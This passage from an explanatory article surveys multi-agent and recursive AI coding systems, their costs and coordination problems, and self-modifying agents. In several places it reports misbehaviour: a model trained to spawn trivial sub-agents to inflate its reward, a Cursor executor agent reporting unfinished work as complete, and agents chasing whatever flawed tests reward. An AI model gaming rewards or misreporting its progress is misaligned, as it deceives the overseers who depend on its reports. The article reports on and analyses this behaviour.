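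The bonus uses an average to discourage the model from starting sub-agents just to raise its reward. Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus based on the number of successful sub-agents. Under that rule, an agent that succeeds and starts 20 sub-agents on trivial tasks can earn 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9, compared with 1.4 under the average. The model soon learned to start many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks. Training slowed, and after about 40 steps the success rate on the real tasks collapsed. Even with the average, a single trivial sub-agent earns the full bonus of 0.4. In two of their three main tests, Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero, which removed the bonus.

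Large trees cause another difficulty in training, because most of the agents are at the bottom. A tree with one root, ten sub-agents and 100 sub-agents below those has 111 agents, and without a correction the lowest level would supply 90 percent of the training signal. Gandhi and colleagues weight the agents so that each level counts equally. In this example, the root gets a weight of 37, each agent on the next level 3.7 and each agent at the bottom 0.37. In a separate comparison on crafting tasks, the full method succeeded 89 percent of the time. The success rate was 75 percent without the weighting, and 79 percent when every sub-agent received the root's reward instead of its own.

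The three main tests compared the recursive agent with a single agent that also had reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

| | Single agent | Recursive agent | Average time, single | Average time, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting tasks, success rate | 20% | 88% | 180.0 s | 73.3 s |
| Long game transcripts, average score | 0.203 | 0.320 | 12.6 s | 175.4 s |
| Web research, success rate | 24% | 40% | 13.3 s | 233.0 s |

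In the crafting tasks, which resemble the game Minecraft, an agent has to make an item from parts that it may first have to make from other parts. The model, which has only four billion weights, trained on recipes four to six levels deep, and the hard tests used recipes seven to nine levels deep. The single agent's context window was large enough for all of these tasks, so lack of space doesn't explain its 20 percent score. The recursive agent took almost three times as many steps on the hard tasks but finished sooner, because 84 percent of its sub-agents across the crafting test ran at the same time as others. The times cover only tasks on which both agents had some success.

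The web research result is weaker. It rests on 50 questions, of which the recursive agent answered 20 and the single agent 12. The recursive agent was also about 18 times slower, because each search depended on the previous one's results and under 2 percent of its delegations could run in parallel. In the same time, the single agent could have attempted each question about 17 times. Nobody knows how often at least one of those attempts would have been right, or whether the agent could have identified the correct answer.

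Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, suggest that hiding irrelevant text helps recursive agents cope with tasks harder than any in their training. They trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model processed the entire calculation in a single sequence, while the recursive model solved each inner expression in a fresh context and passed back only the result. Both were almost perfect on calculations of the lengths they had trained on. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times longer than the training limit, the recursive model got 99.6 percent right and the other 14.2 percent.

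A model with the whole calculation in its context can learn shortcuts, such as copying a nearby number that happened to match the answer in training. The recursive model can't do this, because that number isn't in its context. Even in a longer calculation, many of the inner expressions look like ones it has solved before. But these are tiny models, and the training data showed them exactly how to split each expression. An agent working on a real task has to find the split itself.

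The best-known commercial system of this kind grew by adding more sub-agents instead of more levels. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduces a trained "agent swarm", in which a parent splits a task and runs sub-agents on the parts in parallel. Kimi's announcement lists a maximum of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, and a speed up to 4.5 times that of a single agent. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the swarm has a depth of 1, and Moonshot trained only the parent, keeping the sub-agents fixed at an older version of the model.

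Moonshot had the same problem with useless sub-agents. Its reward encourages parallel work, since the parent otherwise tends to do everything itself, and a separate part of the reward discourages starting sub-agents just to earn credit for parallel work. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the next version, K2.6. It also notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. All these figures are upper limits that the company advertised, so they don't show how many sub-agents a typical task uses or needs.

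### What ends the calls

A full agent tree grows quickly with depth. If every agent above the bottom level starts *b* sub-agents and the tree has depth *d*, the total number of agents is

*N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

Multiplying by *b* and subtracting the original sum cancels everything except the two ends, so *bN* − *N* = *b*^(*d*+1) − 1, and for any width above 1

*N* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1)

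With a width of 10 and a depth of 3, this gives 9,999 / 9 = 1,111 agents.

| Width | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 21 | 85 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 100 | 101 | 10,101 | 1,010,101 |

If each of the 1,111 agents processes 16,000 tokens, like the single-file sub-agents in the forty-file example, the tree processes almost 18 million tokens. A thousand of the agents are on the bottom level, so the model used there determines most of the cost. The root reads only ten reports directly, and the other 1,100 reach it, if at all, as summaries of summaries.

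The most common safeguard is a depth limit. Lumer and colleagues' harness has a default limit of 3. In *AgentSpawn*, Costa (2026) proposes the same limit, with at most four sub-agents running at once under each parent. Gandhi and colleagues set limits from 2 to 12, depending on the task. Commercial products appear to be more cautious. Rombaut found that Codex removes the delegation tools beyond a set depth, and in a May 2026 comparison, Gandhi and colleagues don't credit either Claude Code or Codex with recursion beyond depth 1. Companies can change these limits in any update.

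A depth limit alone does little to limit the total number of agents if each agent can start any number of sub-agents. A script can start one sub-agent for each of 1,772 entries, and if every sub-agent did the same down to depth 3, the tree would have more than five billion agents. Something other than the depth limit would stop a real run before it got that far.

Budgets deal with this better. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), each sub-agent has its own limit on the number of rounds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends limits on every sub-agent's steps, tokens and time, plus a total budget that the parent divides among them. Suppose a root agent has five million tokens and splits them evenly among ten sub-agents, each of which does the same. The shares are 500,000 tokens at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2 and 5,000 at depth 3. If an agent needs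 16,000 tokens to run, the tree can't go past depth 2, whatever the models do. But a budget can run out halfway through useful work, and the parent then has to write its answer from whatever has come back.

Limits and budgets stop a tree, but they don't ensure that it does useful work. Ehrlich and Blackman describe a failure in which an agent passes its entire task to a sub-agent in an identical brief, the sub-agent does the same, and so on, with no agent doing the work. This chain corresponds to the table row with a width of 1. A depth limit of 3 would end it after four agents, three of which had only passed on the brief.

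In Ehrlich and Blackman's coding agent, Volt, a sub-agent can start another sub-agent only if it states which part of the work it is handing over and which part it is keeping. For example, a sub-agent that has to repair a login page might hand over the search for the faulty line and keep the repair. If it can't name anything it will keep, the harness rejects the call and tells it to do the work itself. They argue that each level must then have less to do than the one above, so the calls have to end and no depth limit is necessary.

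The rule is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the calls end. It checks only what an agent writes about the work, and an agent could keep "a final check of the result" while passing on everything else, level after level. Even if the task really shrinks at each level, it can shrink by a tenth each time and never reach zero, because a task described in words, unlike the folders on a disk, has no smallest unit. Volt also exempts parallel delegation, so an agent could hand over nearly its whole task along with a second, trivial one. Ehrlich and Blackman, whose company develops Volt, saw no runaway delegation in their tests. That is encouraging, but a depth limit or a total budget is very easy to add and doesn't depend on what the model writes.

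### When another level pays

How deep Gandhi and colleagues' trained agents went depended on the task. On the long transcripts, nearly every successful run had a depth of 1, because the root agent cut the text into chunks, gave each to a sub-agent and combined the results, and the chunks needed no further splitting. On the crafting tasks, depth varied with the recipe, and on the hardest ones the agents went deeper than the six levels allowed in training. The web research runs fell in between, with an average depth of 2.9 on questions that the single agent could also answer and 4, the maximum, on those that only the recursive agent answered.

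This suggests that a second level is useful when the parent can't list all the pieces at the start. If a parent has to check 1,000 files, it already has the list, and a script can give each file to a sub-agent at depth 1 without filling the parent's context window. A tree in which each parent calls 10 sub-agents would need 1,111 agents for the same files and would add two more rounds of summaries, each of which can lose information. In a crafting task, however, an agent may have to look up the recipe for a part before it can tell which other parts are needed. Similarly, an agent that updates one software library may find that three others depend on the old version, and it is then better placed than the root agent to write the briefs for those.

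The model also has to split tasks well, and even strong models do this unevenly. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems with and without their recursive harness at depth 1. The harness raised its score on the chess problems from 36.6 to 93.0 percent but lowered its score on the mathematics problems from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. When the researchers added hints on how to break the problems down, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 percent. A bad split at the root spoils the work of every agent below it, and with another level, each sub-agent can also split its own task badly.

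A depth of 1 is therefore the sensible default for most work, with one budget for the whole tree and a second level for sub-agents that come across work nobody could have foreseen. The evidence for going deeper comes mainly from 20 questions about pairs and from a synthetic crafting game, where the subtasks are smaller versions of the main task and a program can check every one. None of these experiments compared depths on work that changes real software. The trained agents learned when to stop splitting tasks by practicing on ones with known answers, which a sub-agent repairing an unfamiliar program doesn't have.

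## When more agents help, and how they share one piece of work

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time. The chance that it gets every step right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose that a check after every step catches and repairs nine errors in ten. One step in 1,000 then stays wrong instead of one in 100, and the chance of success becomes

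0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

This is a good argument for adding a second agent, even one that only checks the first one's work. But the calculation assumes that one error doesn't make another more or less likely. In practice, an agent that has misread its task gets many steps wrong in the same run. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more runs with no errors, so 37 percent is probably too low. A checker with the same blind spots as the agent is a bigger problem. If neither can detect half of the errors, and the checker repairs nine in ten of the rest, the chance of success is only 58 percent.

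The calculation also assumes that the check never turns a correct step into a wrong one. If it does this to one correct step in 200, the 90 percent falls to 55 percent.

Keeping runs short also keeps errors from adding up. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites a late-2025 study in which 68 percent of agents in production completed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a ten-step run succeeds 90 percent of the time, about as often as a 100-step run with the check.

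Dividing the work among more agents doesn't by itself make the result more likely to be correct. If a result needs forty correct reports and each sub-agent is right 99 percent of the time, all forty are right 67 percent of the time.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Anthropic's research system beat a single agent by a wide margin, but it probably used almost four times as many tokens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents and teams under the same limit on total rounds, so each agent in a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two other benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations.

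The five arrangements were a single agent and four kinds of team, each with at most four agents. In an independent team, the agents work without contact, and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a parent agent that divides the task and reviews the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate over several rounds. A hybrid team has a parent agent and also lets the other agents exchange some messages directly.

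| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in a crafting game) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
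| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8 percent on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on web research and office tasks, by 9.2 and 5.6 percent. Averaged over all benchmarks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3 percent.

At one extreme, a question about a merger splits naturally, because one agent can read news about regulation, a second can read company filings, and a third can assess the effects on operations. At the other, a single agent in the crafting game makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two jobs were pointless, since a lookup is instantaneous and every agent could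 already see the inventory.

Gandhi and colleagues found the opposite in their crafting tests, where recursive agents did far better than a single agent. But their recipes were up to nine levels deep, and they had trained the model to delegate, so the two results are compatible. Together, they suggest that the type of task matters less than whether a given task has parts worth separating.

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, which is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45 percent. They derive it from a statistical model of all 260 results, in which the benefit of more agents is proportional to

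0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit falls to zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 percent. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. With the other number held fixed, the threshold could lie anywhere from a third of a standard deviation below the average to two thirds above it. The table also has exceptions in both directions. Centralised teams did badly on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored 34.4 percent, and decentralised teams gained on Workbench, where they scored 62.9 percent. It is still reasonable to expect less from a team when a single agent already does well, if only because there is less room to improve.

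In Kim and colleagues' study, independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53 percent. The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralised teams amplify them only 4.4 times because the parent agent catches some before they reach the final answer. This measure uses the tokens in each run's record to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, rather than the increase in wrong answers. The study's independent teams also couldn't vote on or compare answers, a step that most people who run several agents on one problem would include.

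In the statistical model, the coefficient for error amplification is 0.014, with a confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.074, so it is indistinguishable from zero after controlling for the other measures. Central checking may still help, but this experiment doesn't show that it does so by stopping errors from spreading.

The statistical model explains 37.3 percent of the variation in scores among configurations that Kim and colleagues held back from the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0 percent, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full model is better at choosing among the five arrangements, and picks the best one 87 percent of the time. But the held-back configurations come from the same six benchmarks as the ones used for fitting, so this success rate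 may not carry over to a new kind of task.

The evidence on how the number of tools affects teams is also unclear. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools, but Anthropic's post on its research system, in a passage quoted by Arize, lists work with "numerous complex tools" among the strengths of multi-agent systems. In Kim and colleagues' study, decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on Workbench, which has the most tools (16). The paper gives two incompatible scores for hybrid teams on Workbench, about 62 percent and 21 percent.

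These models are now old; the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More recently, Xiang and colleagues found that their single agent matched a delegating version for much less money. They also ran ordinary Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same coding jobs, and it completed three fewer of the 98 stages than the delegating version. But their figures imply that the delegating version cost about 2.6 times as much as Codex, so a team can beat a plain single agent and still be a poor use of money.

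To identify why a team failed, which scores don't show, Kim and colleagues use a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025) that sorts 14 ways multi-agent systems fail into three groups. Specification failures are faults in how the system describes the task or the agents' roles. Anthropic's early brief, "research the semiconductor shortage", would be an example. In inter-agent misalignment, agents fail to work together, for example when two of them wait for each other indefinitely. Verification failures happen when no agent properly checks the result before the system ends the task. Independent raters agreed closely on how to apply the categories, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A taxonomy like this helps to find what went wrong in a run, but it can't show whether a single agent would have avoided the failure.

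### Cognition's case against parallel agents

The best-known argument against teams comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a parent agent that is asked to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One sub-agent misunderstands its task and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. The parent then has to combine the two.

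Copying the user's request into both briefs doesn't solve this, because the request is often only part of a longer conversation, and the parent has usually made decisions of its own before delegating. Yan therefore wants each agent to see the full record of what the others have done. But even then, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's current work, and may choose different visual styles. More generally, he argues that every action involves small unwritten decisions, and that parallel agents will make some of them differently. He recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with another model to compress the agent's history when that history gets too long.

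Other vendors disagreed. Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* compares dismissing multi-agent systems to dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. But the comparison partly supports Yan, because programmers had to restructure their software to benefit from several cores, and steps that depended on each other still ran one after another.

Anthropic published its account of the research system a day after Yan's article. The two disagreed about very little, though many readers took them as opposites. Anthropic's sub-agents searched the web, which rarely involves conflicting decisions, and the company itself thought most coding was a poor fit for multi-agent systems. Yan approved of Claude Code's sub-agents, which at that time answered questions for the main agent and didn't write code. They differed on whether several agents should write parts of the same thing at the same time. Cognition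 held to its position that autumn. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, compares passing a task between agents to a game of telephone.

By the following April, the company was selling its own multi-agent systems. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes three. In the simplest, Devin writes code and a separate agent reviews it before a person does. The reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs per change, and about 58 percent of them are severe. Yan doesn't report how many of the agent's findings are false alarms or how many bugs it misses.

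Cognition found that the reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. This is an exception to the company's first principle, to share as much context as possible. Yan's explanation is that a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it can question a bad instruction as well as a bad implementation. Its context window is also much emptier, and models tend to reason worse as the context grows. Withholding context makes sense for a reviewer because its work doesn't have to fit with anyone else's.

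The second system lets a small, cheap model call a larger one on difficult points. It worked poorly with Cognition's small model, SWE-1.5, which was bad at judging when to call the larger model and what to put in the request. It worked better between strong models from different companies, where each could pass on the work the other did best.

In the third system, a manager agent divides a large task among child agents. The managers had little information about the code but gave overly detailed orders about it, and agents wrongly treated their child agents as having the same information they had. Agents also didn't pass on findings that mattered to the others unless Cognition specifically arranged for this.

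Yan still advises keeping "writes single-threaded", meaning that only one agent changes the code at a time. This seems to conflict with having several child agents work on one migration, unless the rule now means one writer for each separate piece. He calls unstructured groups of agents "mostly a distraction" and says the large demonstrations of early 2026 prove little about ordinary software because each had a simple test of success.

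### Conflicts, locks and stale copies

Long before AI agents existed, programmers had to find ways for many people to edit the same code. They usually share code through a version control system such as Git, which keeps every version of a project in a repository. Each person or agent edits a private copy and records changes in sets called commits. Merging then combines commits from different people or agents.

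Suppose two agents both copy version 10 of a web shop's code. The first changes the delivery fee from $5 to $6 and merges its commit, which creates version 11. Meanwhile, the second changes the same line to $7. When it tries to merge, Git finds two different edits to one line and reports a merge conflict. Somebody then has to choose what the line should say, and if the second agent overwrites the other change or gives up its own, one agent's work is lost.

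A stale copy can cause a fault without a merge conflict. Suppose the first agent renames the function delivery_fee to shipping_fee, while the second, still on version 10, adds a file that calls delivery_fee. The edits don't overlap, so Git merges them without a warning and the program breaks. A compiler would catch this because the old function name no longer exists. If the first agent had changed the function's result from dollars to cents, the program would compile, and only a test that checked a customer's total would reveal the error.

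One remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time use a file. Locks prevent conflicting edits, but they also limit how fast a team can work. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction *f* of its working time, a team of any size can work at most 1/*f* times as fast as one agent. For example, if *f* is ¼, a hundred agents can work at most four times as fast as one.

Agents can also waste effort by doing the same job twice. A shared list of tasks reduces this, but only if the tasks don't overlap and the agents keep the list up to date. Sixteen agents form 120 pairs that might duplicate each other's work, and 2,000 agents form about two million, so large teams depend on someone dividing the work well.

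Tests help with most of these problems, because agents can use them to settle a disagreement without discussing it. When two agents make incompatible changes, a third can combine them and run the tests to see whether both features still work. An agent with an old copy can also run the tests to find out that its change no longer fits. The agents don't need to share a context window for any of this, which is probably why teams of agents have done best on software that already had a clear standard of correctness.

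### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used its agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that hundreds of agents had written over a million lines of code in about a week. He told Willison in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), that the number of agents peaked at about 2,000, with around 300 on each machine.

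Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes in detail the failures that led to the team's design. A single agent lost track of what it was doing and declared success too early. The team then gave a group of equal agents a shared file, protected by a lock, where each could see what the others were doing and claim a task. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents achieved as much as two or three, which by the formula above means that each needed the lock for a third to a half of its time. The team then removed the lock and rejected any edit based on an out-of-date copy. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks over hard ones.

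Separate roles worked better. In one version, a planner wrote a plan, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round, but the slowest worker held up every round. Lin then had the executor do the planning too. With about ten jobs, including research, code review and merging, the executor began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and report unfinished work as complete.

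In the final design, a root planner divides the project and can start sub-planners for parts of it, which can do the same. Workers carry out single tasks on their own copies of the code and don't talk to one another. When a worker finishes, it tells the planner what it did, any concerns it has, and where it departed from the plan. Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

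When Lin required correct code in every commit, a single typo could stop all the agents, because many of them rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Once he allowed small errors, later agents usually repaired them within a few commits, and the error rate stayed roughly constant. The arithmetic at the start of this section is too pessimistic for this kind of work, because an early mistake ruins the result only if nobody repairs it before the end.

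Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). It could display Wikipedia and CNN somewhat slowly, but without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. One agent had switched off JavaScript while others were still working on it. Agents had also used existing libraries for parts they should arguably have written themselves, because nobody had told them which libraries to avoid.

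Cursor did not publish what the project cost, but the project used trillions of tokens. A screenshot in Willison's interview shows one group of agents after 46 hours, with 232 tasks finished, 111 in progress and apparently 12.9 billion tokens sent to the model. That is about 38 million tokens per task, even counting the unfinished tasks as finished. Much of this was presumably the same text, which an agent resends every round.

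Once a run had started, people could stop it but not steer it. Between runs, they designed the harness, put the official web standards in the repository, chose the models, and rewrote the instructions when the results were poor. For example, agents told to implement the standards spent their time on obscure features, and they did little work on speed until the instructions mentioned it and the harness enforced time limits. An early version had a structure that couldn't grow into a full browser, and Lin blames his own specification for this.

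### The same task with better coordination

A later experiment better shows how much coordination matters. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin compared the browser team's harness with a new version on the same task, using the same models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. They had no access to its source code, its tests or the internet, and didn't know that Cursor would grade them on a public test suite with millions of queries.

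After four hours, the new harness scored between 73 and 85 percent, depending on the models, and the old one between 11 and 77 percent. With Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, the old harness produced 68,000 commits in about two hours and caused more than 70,000 merge conflicts, so Cursor paused the run. One file had 7,771 conflicts and edits from 1,173 agents. The new harness made about one seventieth as many commits in the same time and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts over the full four hours.

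Lin attributes the difference to several changes. Planners now record their design decisions in shared documents, and must make sure that no question is settled in two parts of the project. A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, since workers tended to overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own. Workers can report a file that has grown too large, and another agent then splits it up. Several reviewers, each with different information, look for errors. Because Lin made these changes together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

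Cost depended heavily on which model filled each role. Using GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while using Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as the worker cost $1,339. Every version of the new system eventually passed the whole test suite, so the cheaper workers seem to have been good enough once the planner had settled the difficult questions. But Cursor sells Composer, and it apparently ran each combination only once. The graded comparison was also between two teams, so it doesn't show how one well-managed agent would have done on the same task.

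### Anthropic's C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust in nearly 2,000 sessions, for about $20,000. The work took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

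The resulting compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, as well as the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis. This is impressive because Linux contains millions of lines of code that its developers did not write with a new compiler in mind.

The agents worked in parallel on a shared repository, almost without human intervention (InfoQ, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, 2026). Carlini's contribution was to build the harness, tests and feedback that let the agents see whether a change had worked. One summary of his account goes further and says the approach works only if the tests are nearly perfect. Agents that run for two weeks without a person will pursue whatever the tests reward, even where the tests are wrong.

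The compiler has faults that Carlini tried and failed to fix. For example, it can't produce 16-bit code for x86 processors, according to a 2026 link post about the project. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler*. According to Willison, Lattner thinks AI coding automates implementation, which makes design more important. That fits this project, in which the agents wrote the code and a person decided how to measure it.

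### The port of Bun

Unlike the browser, which was an experiment, the port of Bun had to replace software that people already relied on. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages and runs tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate all 535,496 lines of its code from a language called Zig into Rust. He published his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, in July 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

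The whole port took 11 days and cost about $165,000, according to The Decoder. Sumner divided the work among 64 agents, with 16 in each of four copies of the repository, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The agents translated the code in about two days, at some 170 lines of Zig per agent per hour, and each commit went through two adversarial reviews meant to find faults.

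Sumner banned slow commands during the translation, including Cargo, the tool that compiles Rust projects. The agents wrote the entire program without compiling it, and at the end nothing worked. Fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took another 12 hours. In Cursor's method, by contrast, hundreds of agents compiled their code constantly, and the machines' disks became a bottleneck. Sumner could postpone compiling because the original code showed what each part of the new program had to do.

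In a passage Willison quotes, he writes that he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output for problems and telling Claude to change the loop that ran them. He doubted at first that the port would succeed, but decided to merge it after a large share of Bun's existing tests began to pass. The change added more than a million lines, which was more than he could realistically read.

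The new version appears to work reliably. On 19 July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed Claude Code program, which suggests that the new version now runs on millions of computers. This is better evidence than a demonstration, although Anthropic owns the model, Bun and Claude Code, and would hear about most faults before anyone else.

### Why ready-made tests make such a difference

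| | Cursor's browser | C compiler | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | About 2,000 at the peak | 16 | 64 |
| Time | About a week for the main run | Two weeks | 11 days |
| New code | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Cost | Trillions of tokens | About $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Standard of correctness | Web standards and reference images | Tests and existing C programs | The old code and its tests |

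Bun had the best starting point. Its test suite contains a million assertions, each checking a result the program must produce, and they apply whatever language Bun is written in. The old code had also settled nearly all of the small decisions that Yan worries about. Two agents translating neighbouring files don't need to agree on how a function should behave, because the Zig version already defines its behaviour.

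The browser had official standards, but these leave open which features to build first and how fast a page should load, which is where Cursor's agents went wrong. In the SQLite experiment, the agents never saw Cursor's grading tests, so ready-made tests aren't strictly necessary. But the agents had an unusually complete description of the program, an 835-page manual, and the models had very likely seen SQLite's public source code during training.

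Passing the tests also doesn't show that the code is easy to maintain. With Fable 5 as planner, both of Cursor's harnesses eventually passed the entire SQLite suite, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. A company that had to maintain the program would much prefer the shorter version.

Yan's criticism of the demonstrations is therefore largely right. It applies less to Bun, which is software that people use, but even there the agents were reproducing a program that already existed. Many valuable jobs are like that, including ports, migrations and upgrades. For a new product, somebody has to decide what the program should do before anyone can write the tests. Until then, it is safer to have one agent write and several others search, review and advise.

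## AI that rewrites the tools it runs on

The agents that translated Bun also changed an AI system, because Claude Code runs on Bun. An AI system can change three things about itself: its harness, the infrastructure that trains and serves its model, and the model's weights. The infrastructure includes the programs that assign jobs to machines in a data centre and the code that carries out the model's arithmetic on chips. Most published experiments leave the weights unchanged and let an agent edit its harness, because new weights take much longer to produce than a new harness.

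### From proofs to tests

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. In *Gödel Machines*, first published in 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Such a machine starts with axioms, which are statements it takes to be true, about its hardware, its own code and its surroundings. It also has a utility function, a formula for how well it is doing. As *2006* (2007) explains, a proof searcher works through pairs of a proof and a new program until a proof shows that switching to the program would increase utility. The machine then makes the switch, which may replace the proof searcher too. The condition for a rewrite is roughly

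expected utility of switching now > expected utility of searching further

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might still find, so a small improvement that blocks a larger one fails the test. This let Schmidhuber show that every rewrite the machine makes is the best possible one by the machine's own utility function.

Nobody knows how to prove that a change to a coding agent will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests, which may not help even though it seems certain to. A tool designed for one project may confuse the agent on another, and its effect also depends on the model's training. A proof would need axioms from which to predict what a network with billions of weights will do on tasks it has never seen.

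The practical alternative is to make a change and test it. An early example with a language model is the *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023). It starts with an improver, a short program that takes another program and uses a language model to look for a better version. Because the improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code:

*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model, and *û* scores an improver by how much it improves other programs. *L* is the same in every round, so only the code around it gets better.

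### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied this idea to a complete coding agent. (Their lead author, Jenny Zhang, is not the Zhang of *Recursive Language Models*.) Their system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. This starting agent consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a command line and an editing tool that can only show or overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps:

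1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's log from a failed task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents attempt 200 in total.
5. The system stores the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

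The choice of parent is random, but each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *α* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has three children gets a weight of 0.5 × ¼ = 0.125. One that solves only 30 percent but has no children gets 0.119, so the system is almost as likely to pick it.

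Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, and for 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent, full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
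| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the parent is always the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive matters most. Without it, one bad edit damages every later agent, and the system makes almost no progress. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

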